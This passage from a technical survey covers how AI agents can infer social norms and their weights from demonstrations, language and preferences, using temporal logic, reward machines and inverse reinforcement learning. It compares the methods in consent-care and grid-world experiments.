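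Reward machines can express more than temporal formulas can. Shah and colleagues cite a proof that goals written in several formal languages can be translated into reward machines, while the reverse is not always possible. For example, a reward machine can give a reward for every second delivery, but LTL cannot express this rule because it cannot distinguish odd counts from even ones.

A recovered machine need not describe a norm, because people pay for many things that nobody is obliged to do. A machine learned from a courier's pay per parcel would describe the pay scheme but not traffic law. A charge of 5 for entering the bedroom produces the same machine whether it is a fine or a fee for using the room, but only a fine implies that the robot should stay out. The machine also reproduces the designer's mistakes. One of the reward schemes for the care-home robot favoured the risky short route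 past the bedroom, and a perfect learner would recover a rule that favours it too.

### Translating instructions

People usually state norms in words. In 2009, Dzifcak, Scheutz and colleagues translated instructions for a robot into temporal logic. Their dictionary gave each word a grammatical role and a piece of a formula, and the grammar assembled the pieces. Such a system can't handle words missing from its dictionary. Language models accept almost any wording, but they can return a well-formed formula whose meaning differs from that of the instruction.

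Reported error rates differ widely. The system in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) restricts its output to grammatical formulas and repairs faulty ones. It produced correct syntax 93.7 percent of the time, but only 27.8 percent of its formulas were equivalent to the intended ones, an error rate of 72.2 percent. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each given five worked examples, produced equivalent formulas between 12.9 and 15.4 percent of the time. These general-purpose models were all released in 2024, so the comparison provides little evidence about the models of late 2026.

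*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reported far better results. With a few examples and no special training, current models approached or reached perfect scores on most of the benchmark. They did well when a requirement split clearly into a trigger, a response and a time period.

Much of the gap probably comes from the task. A translator for a robot has to connect each phrase to the right proposition, such as "the old lady's room" to *bedroom*. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) found that accuracy drops severely when a benchmark requires this step, called *grounding*. The norm's structure also matters. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026), success fell with larger formulas, more deeply nested temporal operators and larger automata, while the length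 of the instruction had a less consistent effect.

The errors that remain on easy requirements would be serious in a norm. Models often reversed an if–then statement. "The robot may enter the bedroom only if the patient has called" should become G (*bedroom* → *called*), but the reverse, G (*called* → *bedroom*), turns a limited permission into a duty. Given a rule that only the person who started a call may talk and the others may only listen, models often formalised the half about one party and left out the other.

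Automatic checks catch few errors of this kind. In the NeuroNL2LTL test, 86.2 percent of the outputs were grammatical, possible to satisfy and not trivially true, so at least two thirds of the formulas that passed all three checks had the wrong meaning. Example traces work better, and the 2025 benchmark supplies some that satisfy the intended formula and some that violate it. A trace in which the robot enters without a call would expose the reversed formula, because that formula accepts it.

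### Which errors more evidence can correct

With more demonstrations, a learner is less likely to mistake a coincidence, such as an order that happened to occur three times in a row, for a norm. But more demonstrations don't help it rule out a steady habit, and they rarely reveal prohibitions for situations that demonstrators avoid or never meet. Innes and Ramamoorthy, in *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications*, note that a rule against moving a hand fast near fragile objects is easy to state but may take many demonstrations to convey. They let the demonstrator add such rules afterwards as LTL statements, for example that the robot must not tip a cup until it is close to the bowl.

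Observing a larger community keeps a learner from mistaking one person's habit for a norm, since others don't share the habit. It doesn't help when everyone behaves the same way for some other reason, as with the dirty river. Reactions to a breach could distinguish such a regularity from a norm. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan left punishment out of their experiments but note that it would be evidence that a norm exists. Observing further rewards can correct a mistaken guess about which past events matter for payment, but it can't settle whether the payment reflects an obligation.

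An explicit statement can settle that question directly. At the dinner table, one sentence saying that the order of the cutlery doesn't matter would have corrected an error that remained after 71 demonstrations. A better translator reduces misreadings, but it cannot supply an exception that the speaker forgot to mention or reveal that people ignore the rule in practice. Observed behaviour can do both, so the two kinds of evidence complement each other. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that a language model could supply the prior probabilities of norms, which a learner would then update by observation.

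## Inferring how much each norm matters

Two care workers can accept the same norms and still act differently when the norms conflict. For example, one might interrupt a telephone call to warn of a wet floor while the other waits. In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, Kasenberg and Scheutz take the formulas as given and infer their weights from what a demonstrator does when it can't obey them all. Only conflicts provide evidence, because a demonstrator that can obey every norm will do so whatever the weights are.

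### From violation costs to weights

The apprentice looks for the weights under which a norm-following agent would behave most like the demonstrator, by comparing two policies in the product MDP. The first is the *observed policy* π° from norm inference, which chooses with equal probability among the actions that the demonstrator took in each product state.

The other policy predicts what an agent with weights w would do. The optimal policy for w would be the natural choice, but it jumps from one action to another as the weights change, so an algorithm that improves the weights in small steps gets no guidance from it. It also gives suboptimal actions a probability of zero, which leaves the measure of difference below undefined. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore use a *Boltzmann policy*, which favours actions with a low violation cost but never excludes any:

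π_w(s, a) = exp(−β Viol_w(s, a)) / Σ exp(−β Viol_w(s, a′)).

Here s is a product state, Viol_w(s, a) is the lowest expected violation cost after action a, and the sum runs over all actions a′. As β increases, the policy approaches the optimal one. With β = 150, the value used in the paper's experiment, an action whose expected violation cost is 0.01 lower than that of its only alternative is chosen with probability 0.82. If the difference is 0.05, the probability is above 0.999.

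The difference between the two policies in a state is their relative entropy,

C_w(s) = Σ π°(s, a) ln( π°(s, a) / π_w(s, a) ),

which is zero when they agree. If the demonstrator always takes one action and the Boltzmann policy gives that action a probability of 0.82, then C_w(s) = −ln 0.82 ≈ 0.20. The objective is the expected discounted sum of these differences along a trajectory of the observed policy:

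Obj(w) = E[ C_w(s₀) + γ C_w(s₁) + γ² C_w(s₂) + … ].

States that the demonstrator never visited count as zero. (The paper's wording assigns the zero to the visited states, which would leave nothing to minimise.)

The apprentice lowers the objective by gradient descent. Let v(s, a) be the list of expected violation costs for the separate norms, before weighting, so that Viol_w = w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ. The gradient in each state is approximately

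β [ Σ π°(s, a) v(s, a) − Σ π_w(s, a) v(s, a) ].

If the demonstrator's actions violate a norm less than the Boltzmann policy's actions do, that norm's entry is negative, so the descent step raises the norm's weight.

The formula is approximate because it treats v as fixed. But v depends on the weights, since an agent with different weights would also act differently later on. Kasenberg and Scheutz report that the approximation works well in practice, which makes sense because the weights affect v only by changing which policy is optimal, and the same policy usually stays optimal over a range of weights. Once value iteration has converged, the ignored term is therefore zero except at the boundaries between ranges. The algorithm is less exact in its early stages because, to save time, it runs only one round of value iteration between weight updates.

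After each step, the apprentice projects the weights back onto the set of vectors whose entries are non-negative and sum to one. For example, (0.9, 0.2) becomes (0.85, 0.15). The total is arbitrary because multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged. The running time is exponential in the number of norms, as is the planner's.

### Two norms on a small grid

The test world is a three-by-three grid. The left column contains a good cell at the top, a bad cell in the middle and the agent's starting cell at the bottom. Each move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise takes the agent in one of the other three directions. If a move would take the agent off the grid, the agent stays where it is.

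The demonstrator has two norms, G *goodCell* with weight w₁ and G ¬*badCell* with weight w₂. The apprentice also considers two "distraction" norms that the demonstrator doesn't have, G ¬*goodCell* (w₃) and G *badCell* (w₄). Kasenberg and Scheutz picked one pair of weights from each of four regimes of behaviour and gave the apprentice ten episodes of ten steps for each pair.

| Ratio w₂/w₁ | What the demonstrator does | True w₁, w₂ | Recovered w₁, w₂, w₃, w₄ | Policy recovered in every cell |
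|---|---|---|---|---|
| below about 1.82 | goes straight through the bad cell | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.668, 0.332, 0, 0 | yes |
| 1.82 to 9.5 | goes round through the centre | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.324, 0.673, 0.002, 0 | yes |
| 9.5 to 14 | goes round by the right-hand side | 0.08, 0.92 | 0.082, 0.898, 0, 0.019 | yes |
| above 14 | gives up on the good cell | 0.06, 0.94 | 0, 0.934, 0.066, 0 | no |

Simple arithmetic explains two of the boundaries. The route through the centre takes four moves and the direct route takes two, so the detour adds a penalty of about 2w₁ for extra time outside the good cell and avoids one of w₂. Without slips or discounting, the two routes would break even at a ratio of 2, close to the reported 1.82. The last boundary comes from the slips. At each step, an agent trying to stay in the good cell slips down into the bad one with probability 0.2/3, or one in fifteen. Once a step in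 the bad cell carries about fourteen times the penalty of a step outside the good one, staying is no longer worth the risk.

The recovered weights fall in the right regime in all four cases, and in the first three they reproduce the demonstrator's policy exactly, including in a cell where the apprentice had never seen the demonstrator act. This was close to a best case, because the demonstrations came from Kasenberg and Scheutz's own planner, which minimised the same kind of cost that the apprentice assumed.

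### Why the exact weights stay unknown

Kasenberg and Scheutz did not expect to recover the exact weights, since the apprentice learns about them only through behaviour. If w₁ and w₂ add up to one, the regimes correspond to these ranges of w₁:

- above 0.355 (straight through the bad cell);
- 0.095 to 0.355 (through the centre);
- 0.067 to 0.095 (by the right-hand side);
- below 0.067 (away from the good cell).

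Every value within a range produces the same behaviour. A demonstrator with a ratio of 3 and one with a ratio of 9 both go through the centre, so the apprentice would recover a ratio of about 2.1 in either case. Where its estimate falls within the range depends on technical choices such as β. The third result is much closer to the true value than the first (0.082 for a true value of 0.08, against 0.668 for 0.5), mostly because its range is so narrow that any w₁ in it would have been within 0.016 of the truth.

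The distraction norms add a second ambiguity. At every step the agent is either in the good cell or outside it, so it breaks exactly one of G *goodCell* and G ¬*goodCell*. Adding the same amount to both weights raises every policy's penalty equally. The optimal policy therefore depends only on the differences w₁ − w₃ and w₂ − w₄, and the weights (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) give the same optimal policy as (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). The apprentice prefers the second set because larger differences make the Boltzmann policy more likely to choose optimal actions, which matches a demonstrator that never takes a suboptimal one. A distraction norm about something like the centre cell would have been a harder test, since it could have explained some of the detours.

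In the fourth regime the difference w₁ − w₃ has the wrong sign, so the apprentice infers that the demonstrator mildly prefers to stay out of the good cell when it actually mildly prefers to be in it. Kasenberg and Scheutz suspect that β was too small. The demonstrations probably contributed too, because an agent that stays away from the good cell provides little evidence about whether it prefers to be there.

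### Using the weights somewhere else

Kasenberg and Scheutz want learned weights to guide an agent through new conflicts, where the ambiguity can matter. In the second regime, for example, the agent might now have to choose between crossing four bad cells and taking a detour ten steps longer. Ignoring slips and discounting, the costs are as follows.

| | Crossing | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
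| Demonstrator (0.25, 0.75) | 4 × 0.75 = 3.00 | 10 × 0.25 = 2.50 | detour |
| Apprentice (0.324, 0.673) | 4 × 0.673 = 2.69 | 10 × 0.324 = 3.24 | crossing |

The apprentice matched the demonstrator in every cell of the old grid, but here it does the opposite of what the demonstrator does. With the weights from the fourth regime, it would do worse. In a grid without a bad cell, the demonstrator would go to the good cell and stay there, while the apprentice would avoid it.

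The vacuum robot's weights would be similarly hard to recover. Suppose an apprentice watches the robot clean up broken glass even though doing so damages the robot. On the one-step comparison, this shows only that the weight against injuring humans is at least eight times the weight against damage, while the true ratio is 200.

### Choosing the dilemmas

Demonstrations in more varied conflicts narrow the range of possible weight ratios. A choice between crossing n bad cells and a detour of k extra steps shows whether w₂/w₁ is above or below k/n. The dilemma in the table has k/n = 2.5, so seeing the demonstrator's choice would have prevented the apprentice's mistake. In the vacuum robot's world, lowering the probability that the human walks in on the glass from 0.125 to 0.01 would also help narrow the range. If the robot still vacuumed, the weight against injury would have to be at least about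 100 times the weight against damage.

An apprentice that can choose its dilemmas learns faster than one that waits for them. If it knows that the ratio lies between 1.82 and 9.5, a dilemma with k/n = 12 is useless because the answer is already certain. A dilemma with k/n near the middle of the range, such as k = 17 and n = 3, cuts the range in half. Six such dilemmas would reduce its width from 7.68 to about 0.12. More norms require more dilemmas because there are more ratios to determine.

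Kasenberg and Scheutz propose that agents should pose new moral dilemmas to people in this way. They argue that explicit formulas make this easier, because the agent can invent worlds with strange dynamics as long as the same propositions apply. They did not test the idea. *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues, 2024) presents an active method for cars that must obey traffic rules, with the aim of asking the user fewer questions.

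Choosing questions well requires assumptions about how people answer them. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, argue that research in moral psychology casts doubt on such assumptions for moral judgments. When they simulated people whose preferences violate the assumptions, active learning in some settings did no better than random questions, or did worse. This can happen with the halving procedure. If someone carelessly gives one wrong answer, the apprentice discards the half of the range that contains the true ratio and asks all its later questions about the other half. A person may also have no fixed ratio, for example because they tolerate a brief violation but refuse a long one whatever the alternative.

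### Weights that cannot excuse a violation

In Kasenberg and Scheutz's method, the weights determine which norm the agent breaks. Later work on driving and robotics often uses weights only to rank trajectories that are equally safe or equally unsafe. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) learned such weights by gradient descent or random sampling. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) turned the search into a mixed-integer linear program, which can find the best weights for the data given enough time. The method accepts pairwise comparisons, full rankings or demonstrations.

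The method uses signal temporal logic, where each trajectory has a *robustness*, a number that is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. A car that drives 10 km/h below the limit has a robustness of 10 for the speed rule. For two rules joined by "and", each rule's robustness is multiplied by its weight, and the smaller result is the trajectory's score. Suppose trajectory A has robustness 10 and 1 for the two rules, and trajectory B has 2 and 2. With equal weights of 1, A scores 1 and B scores 2. If the second rule's weight is raised to 5, A scores 5 and B still scores 2, so the order reverses. A trajectory that breaks either rule has a negative score under any positive weights, so it always ranks below A and B.

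This guarantee helps when users can't judge safety reliably, but not when every option breaks some rule and the agent has to decide which rule matters more. The weights can still change the ranking of violating trajectories, but they measure margins, not the seriousness of the harm, unless the designer builds seriousness into the rules.

One test used Formula 1 races at Monza. The temporal logic formula had five clauses, covering starting position, lap times, pit stops, the gap to the car ahead and laps completed. Karagulle and colleagues learned the weights from the finishing orders of 2021, 2022 and 2024 and applied them to 2025. Among cars that finished, the learned weights ordered 92.9 percent of training pairs correctly, compared with an average of 86.7 percent for random sampling. On the 2025 race, the figures were 81.7 percent for the learned weights and 82.5 percent for random sampling,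 so a better fit to past races didn't improve the predictions.

The weights were also less stable than calling them "importance" suggests. Starting position mattered most when the data excluded cars that did not start or finish, but lap times did when those cars were included. Without the lap-time clause, accuracy on the fuller data was 90.2 percent in training and 64.7 percent in the 2025 race. The remaining weights had compensated for the missing clause in the training races but not in the 2025 race. An apprentice that lacks one of the demonstrator's norms could fail in the same way.

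For a given formula, some preferences cannot be represented by any choice of weights. *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank* (Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two conditions joined by "and" and four trajectories whose margins are (8, 1/8), (2, 1/2), (1/2, 2) and (1/8, 8). Varying the weights produces only 7 of the 24 possible rankings. None of the 7 puts (8, 1/8) and (1/8, 8) in the top two places, so the formula cannot represent the preferences of someone who likes those two best. Joining the formula to a copy of itself with "or" leaves its logical meaning unchanged, but the new formula can produce all 24 rankings because each copy has its own weights.

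### Learning priorities instead of weights

When norms are ranked, the apprentice has to learn their order. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) does this for 19 driving rules, which allow more than 10³⁵ orders. It sorts the rules into groups, such as "safety-critical" and "road compliance", and ranks the groups. Starting from a default order, its algorithm swaps groups as long as this improves agreement with people's choices between pairs of trajectories.

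On a public dataset of 92 traffic scenarios, the default rule order agreed with human preferences in about 81 percent of comparisons. Giving each scenario its own order, with safety-critical rules always on top, raised this to about 86 percent. Some of the gain may be overfitting, since 92 separate orders can fit a good deal of noise. Individual annotators agreed with the majority only about 84 percent of the time.

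*Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* learns temporal goals and their partial order together, without assuming that the formulas are known. A person compares pairs of event sequences and may call them equally good or incomparable. The algorithm is certain to find the right answer only if the comparisons form a "characteristic sample", which distinguishes every part of the true preference from the alternatives. Deciding whether an automaton of a given size fits the comparisons is NP-complete. *A Framework for Learning Scoring Rules in Autonomous Driving Planning Systems* (2025) also learns rules and their parameters together, but from demonstrations of good driving alone. Kasenberg planned in 2018 to combine norm inference with inverse norm conflict resolution for the same purpose.

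Learning formulas and weights together matters because a wrong formula can look like a wrong weight. In one of Chang and colleagues' scenarios, several pedestrians walk up close to the car. The default priority order favours swerving to keep a safe distance, but most annotators wanted the car to hold its course, so the algorithm ranked predictable driving above safe distances for that scenario. Chang and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people judge the car less harshly when the pedestrians caused the violation. If so, the default order was right, and the distance rule should have distinguished between the car approaching a pedestrian and a pedestrian approaching the car.

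## Norm inference compared with inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function rather than a formula, as norm inference does. In 2016, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark proposed IRL as a way to achieve value alignment, the goal of making AI systems act as people want them to. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz replied in *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (2017) that IRL by itself cannot teach an agent to behave ethically. In 2018, Kasenberg and colleagues compared IRL with norm inference in two small experiments.

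### The case against IRL

An apprentice that learns from behaviour also learns the demonstrator's faults. If the demonstrator shoplifts because the expected punishment is low, the apprentice will learn to shoplift. Arnold and colleagues concede that any method that learns morality by observation has this problem, so norm inference has it too. They object to IRL in particular because its opacity makes the mistake hard to correct afterwards, for instance by talking to the apprentice.

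A related complaint is that the apprentice rarely sees the situations that norms forbid. Even when it sees the right behaviour, it learns what to do but not why. In an example from Arnold and colleagues, two people attend to someone in pain. One calls a nurse, and the other rushes over and holds the person's hand. The two responses contradict each other as behaviour, but both fulfil the same norm.

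They also argue that society judges an agent by more than its conduct, and expects it to state its intentions, its reasons, the norms it follows, and what it would have done in other circumstances. Someone standing in line can explain that they want a ticket, or that this is how a line works. A record of the preferences revealed by their behaviour provides neither explanation.

The criticism that IRL is opaque applies to some versions much more than others. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so it can be read as a list of numbers. The algorithm in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* builds its own features by joining simpler ones with "and". The apprentice can reuse these features in a new environment, an advantage that Kasenberg and Scheutz claim for formulas. In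 *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection*, Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues (2024) automatically selected a small set of features and obtained rewards in an explicit form. People can inspect and correct such rewards, but the rewards still don't distinguish a rule from a preference.

The remaining argument is mathematical. In any MDP with a Markovian reward, which depends only on the latest state, action and next state, some stationary deterministic policy is optimal. If no stationary policy obeys a norm, no Markovian reward can teach it. Arnold and colleagues illustrate this with three states and two norms:

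- after p, the agent must bring about q and then r;
- after s, it must bring about q and then something other than r.

State s₀ has the label p, state s₁ has q, and state s₂ has both r and s. From s₀ or s₂, the agent can only go to s₁. In s₁, it chooses between a₁, which leads to s₂, and a₂, which leads to s₀. To comply, it must choose a₁ if it came from s₀ and a₂ if it came from s₂, so the right action in s₁ alternates.

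A stationary deterministic policy always makes the same choice in s₁. Choosing a₂ is wrong every time, and choosing a₁ is right only the first time, because after that the agent always arrives from s₂. A policy that chooses each action with equal probability is wrong half the time. Arnold and colleagues give a failure rate of 50 percent for all these policies. For the deterministic ones, that is correct only if the count includes steps at which the agent has no choice, but their conclusion holds with either count.

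### Two kinds of demonstrator, two kinds of apprentice

An apprentice usually doesn't know whether its demonstrator is following norms or maximising a reward. Kasenberg and colleagues consider all four combinations.

| | Demonstrator maximises a reward | Demonstrator follows a norm |
|---|---|---|
| **IRL** | works, if the reward is Markovian | cannot represent norms that depend on the past |
| **Norm inference** | can still find regularities in the behaviour | works in principle |

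Kasenberg and colleagues call their argument a "normative wager". If norm inference does tolerably well with both reward-driven and norm-governed demonstrators, and IRL fails badly with one of them, norms are the safer choice. The experiments test only two of the four combinations of method and demonstrator. For the other two, they assume without argument that IRL works with reward-driven demonstrators, and they rely on the 2017 results for norm inference with norm-governed ones.

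### The consent experiment

The experiment on IRL concerns a robot that looks after an ailing person. The robot should give care if and only if the person wants it, but the person only signals a change of mind now and then, so the robot has to act on the last signal. At each step, the person gives consent with probability 0.1, withdraws it with probability 0.1 and otherwise gives no signal. The robot chooses between *care* and *nocare*. The state records the current signal and whether the robot gave care at the previous step, which makes six states. The norm is

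G ( (*consentGiven* → ((X *careGiven*) U *consentWithdrawn*)) ∧ (*consentWithdrawn* → ((¬X *careGiven*) U *consentGiven*)) ).

In each of 500 trials, Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner produced 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each. A standard inverse reinforcement learning program inferred a reward from them, treating each of the six states as a separate feature. The resulting policy ran for 30 trajectories of 30 steps each and, in every trial, took the wrong action on 30 to 70 percent of steps.

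Kasenberg and colleagues attribute the failure of inverse reinforcement learning to a lack of memory, arguing that the right action depends on the last signal but the state contains that signal only at the moment the person gives it. They did not run norm inference on the same demonstrations, so the experiment does not compare the two methods.

### The norm can be obeyed without memory

The experiment's definitions allow a check that Kasenberg and colleagues do not make. The state includes *careGiven*, from which a robot that has obeyed the norm so far can tell what the person wants. The following policy uses only the current state.

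| Current signal | Care at the previous step? | Action |
|---|---|---|
| consent given | yes or no | *care* |
| consent withdrawn | yes or no | *nocare* |
| none | yes | *care* |
| none | no | *nocare* |

When the person gives consent, the robot gives care. This makes *careGiven* true at the next step, so the robot keeps giving care until the person withdraws consent. After a withdrawal, it likewise withholds care until the person consents again. The formula also requires every consent to be followed eventually by a withdrawal and every withdrawal by a new consent, and with these signal probabilities both happen with probability one. The policy therefore satisfies the norm with probability one. It can do this while being stationary and deterministic because *careGiven* records the robot's last action, which depends on the last signal.

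A Markovian reward can teach this policy, for example by paying 1 for the action in the table and 0 for the other one. IRL failed because the program could reward only states. In this world, the current state has no influence on the next one. The robot's action alone determines the next value of *careGiven*, and the next signal is random. The long-run value of an action is therefore

Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | a) V(s′),

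where V(s′) is the value of continuing from the next state. The sum does not depend on s, so the difference between *care* and *nocare* is the same in all six states. Whatever reward IRL infers, the best policy is to give care always, to give it never, or to do anything at all because both actions are equally good everywhere.

The reported error rates fit this diagnosis. If the person starts out not wanting care, a robot that never gives care is wrong about 42 percent of the time on average over 30 steps, and a robot that always gives it is wrong about 58 percent of the time. Over the 900 steps of a trial, the error rate would typically differ from these averages by about 4 percentage points by chance. If some trials produced one policy and some the other, the error rates across 500 trials would range from roughly 30 to 70 percent.

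A better search for rewards would not have helped. Abbeel and Ng guarantee that their apprentice performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward, provided that this reward is a weighted sum of the known features. A robot could meet this guarantee by tossing a suitably weighted coin once and then giving care at every step or at none. On average it would visit each of the six states as often as the demonstrator does, so it would earn the same expected reward under every weighting of the states. But it would still treat the person wrongly about half the time.

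### A consent norm that needs memory

The argument about memory still holds if the current state sometimes fails to record the robot's earlier conduct. Suppose the patient occasionally leaves the room for one step, and the robot can give care only while the patient is present. When the patient returns without a new signal, *careGiven* is false whether or not they still want care. The robot is then in the same state with a patient who consented before leaving as with one who withdrew consent, though it should treat them differently.

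No Markovian reward can solve this, even one that depends on actions and next states. In the state after the patient's return, such a reward either makes one of the two actions better or makes them equally good. An automaton with one state for "last signal was consent" and another for "last signal was withdrawal" distinguishes the two cases, so a stationary policy in the product MDP can treat both patients correctly. The three-state example from 2017 needs memory for the same reason.

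The original experiment also shows that using the robot's past actions as its memory is fragile. If the robot gives care by mistake, *careGiven* is true at the next step, and the robot repeats the mistake until the next signal. A robot that remembered the signal itself would correct the error immediately.

### Adding the past to the state

Kasenberg and colleagues expect the objection that IRL could find a suitable reward if the state included the patient's current wish. Even a reward that depends only on states could then favour those in which the robot has just done what the patient wants. They answer that this objection must rest on at least one of three assumptions.

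- Designers know in advance which past events matter. They consider this virtually equivalent to knowing the norm, in which case the agent has nothing left to learn.
- The state contains everything that could matter, and in the limit this is the whole history. The agent would then never be in the same state twice, so it could not apply what it had learned in one state to another.
- The agent extends the state as it learns. They point out that norm inference already does this through the automaton for each candidate formula.

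The answer to the first assumption is too strong. A designer can know that consent matters without knowing whether it lapses after an hour or whether relatives can give it on the patient's behalf. Recording the last consent signal still leaves these details to be learned. Norm inference also requires foresight, because someone has to supply propositions such as *consentGiven*. Kasenberg and colleagues accept this, but observe that IRL usually needs hand-made features too. They add that neural networks might learn the propositions from raw sensor data, with some loss of interpretability.

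The third assumption is not a reason to prefer formulas to rewards. Methods that learn a reward machine from behaviour, such as the one in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, combine a reward with a memory learned from the data. Kasenberg and colleagues allow for such mechanisms and mention that a recurrent neural network could store the history, though they suspect that this would be too hard to interpret for ethical uses. Their argument is therefore against standard IRL, which uses a fixed state space.

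### What Markovian rewards can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, study the limits of Markovian rewards more generally. They consider three ways to define a task: a set of acceptable stationary, deterministic policies, a partial ranking of such policies, or a partial ranking of trajectories. They prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markovian reward can express.

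One of the paper's examples has a left state and a right state, and the task is to choose a different action in each. Two policies are acceptable: action 1 on the left and action 2 on the right, or the reverse. If a reward makes both policies optimal, each action is optimal in each state, so choosing action 1 in both states is also optimal, although the task forbids it. The same problem arises for a robot on a grid that may pick any direction but must always move in that direction, if the state records only its position.

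These tasks need no memory in the sense of the 2018 argument, because each acceptable policy depends only on the current state. But a reward cannot express the requirement that the choices match. Many conventions have this form, such as passing people on the left in every corridor or on the right in every corridor, but not mixing the two. The formula G *left* ∨ G *right* expresses this directly if the propositions record the side on which the robot last passed someone. Once the state records that side, however, a Markovian reward for repeating it works as well. The contents of the state therefore matter at least as much as the choice between rewards and formulas, as with *careGiven* in the consent experiment.

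*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) disputes another of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples, in which two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. Both policies lead to the same outcomes, so someone who cares only about outcomes has no reason to prefer one to the other. This reply seems right, but the difficulty about matching choices remains.

Abel and colleagues also give polynomial-time algorithms that, for a finite environment with known transition probabilities, find a suitable reward or report that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm is a linear program that looks for a reward that makes each acceptable policy better than every policy that differs from it in one action. A designer could use it to check whether a reward can express a norm before choosing IRL. In tests on small random environments, most with four states and three actions,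 rewards could express some but not all of the random tasks in nearly every setting. They could express fewer tasks when the acceptable policies had less in common.

Their result about several environments supports the case for formulas more directly. A task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, so a designer who chooses a reward has to know where the agent will act. A formula expresses the same requirement wherever its propositions apply, although the agent may not be able to satisfy it everywhere.

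*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives one ranking of policies that LTL can induce but Markovian rewards cannot, and another that Markovian rewards can induce but LTL cannot. In a deterministic environment, a deterministic policy either satisfies a formula or doesn't, so LTL cannot rank three such policies from best to worst. Kasenberg and Scheutz remove this limit by adding numerical violation costs and weights to the logic.

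### Constraints and whole histories

Inverse constrained learning is intermediate between IRL and norm inference. The apprentice already knows the reward for the demonstrator's task and looks for constraints that explain why the demonstrator didn't choose an option with a higher reward. Suppose the care-home robot loses 1 point per step, yet the demonstrator always takes the long route through the gallery to the ward. A limit on the probability of entering the bedroom explains the detour if the limit is between the long route's probability of about 0.04 and the short route's 0.2.

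An inferred constraint resembles a norm more than a reward does, because it separates the demonstrator's goal from what the demonstrator would not do while pursuing it. The apprentice can therefore apply the constraint to a different task. But the apprentice has to know the reward first. If it wrongly assumed that the demonstrator cared only about speed, it could infer that the bedroom was prohibited when the demonstrator just liked the view from the gallery. Like a Markovian reward, a constraint on single states and actions also cannot treat two patients differently when the state is the same.

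Learners that condition on whole histories are a more serious challenge to the 2018 argument. Kasenberg and colleagues call using entire trajectories as states "obviously" intractable. That holds for a learner with a separate table entry for each trajectory, because even the six states of the consent experiment allow more than 10²³ sequences of 30 states. Abel and colleagues also set history-based rewards aside, partly because the number of histories grows so fast with their length.

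The objection that rewards cannot represent norms that depend on history is much weaker for language models. A language model computes each word of its answer from all the text in its context window. It generalises from similar texts in its training data, so it does not need to have seen the same history before. If someone withdraws consent early in a conversation, the withdrawal remains part of the input to every later answer until it drops out of the window. A reward used in training can also depend on the complete conversation, so it need not be Markovian in the latest message.

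The remaining difference is how much assurance each approach gives. An automaton for the consent norm has a known state for "consent withdrawn", and the planner takes that state into account at every step. A trained model can also respond correctly to the withdrawal, but its architecture doesn't ensure this, so a designer has to test its behaviour, for example on long conversations in which consent changes several times.

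### Norms where there are none

The second experiment in 2018 tested the opposite case, in which the demonstrator had rewards but no norms. The demonstrator moved on a 4 × 4 grid, where each move went in a random wrong direction with probability 0.2. Kasenberg and colleagues drew a reward for each cell from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, computed the best policy, and recorded 30 trajectories of 30 steps. The apprentice had one proposition per cell. It searched for formulas, planned with all the Pareto-efficient ones, and collected rewards in 30 episodes. Kasenberg and colleagues ran 50 trials.

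In many cases the apprentice earned nearly as much reward as the demonstrator. Kasenberg and colleagues show this in a scatter plot but give no average or success rate. The plot includes a point for every Pareto-efficient formula, whereas an apprentice in use would have to choose one formula without seeing the rewards. They did not run IRL on the same grids, so it is unknown how much reward, if any, the apprentice lost by inferring norms instead.

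The grids probably suit norm inference fairly well. Each cell has an independent reward, so the best policy often heads for one good cell, or a few neighbouring ones, and stays nearby. If the cell lies against a wall, the agent can stay put with a probability of at least 0.8 by moving into the wall. A formula of length 2, meaning that the agent is always in that cell, then describes most of the behaviour. Such a formula would describe less of the behaviour of a demonstrator that balanced several rewards.

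Kasenberg and colleagues interpret this result using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways of predicting what something will do. The *physical stance* is to treat it as matter that obeys physical laws. The *design stance* is to consider what it is for. The *intentional stance* is to treat it as an agent with beliefs, desires and intentions, and doing so can predict its behavior well even if it has none. Kasenberg and colleagues regard norm inference as an intentional stance. The apprentice assumes that the demonstrator has an explicit objective and remembers relevant events. This assumption can be useful even when it is false, as it was on the grids.

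The appeal justifies norm inference as a method of prediction, but the same justification can be given for IRL, which also ascribes something like a desire to the demonstrator and assumes that the demonstrator pursues it rationally. Kasenberg and colleagues answer that a reward maximiser lacks an explicit objective and any memory beyond the state, but this again applies only to rewards over a fixed state space.

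In ethical training, inferring a norm that nobody holds can do harm even if the norm is useful, because the apprentice treats a preference as an obligation. On the grid, the apprentice loses at most some reward, but in a household it might try to make others comply.

### Explanations from violated norms

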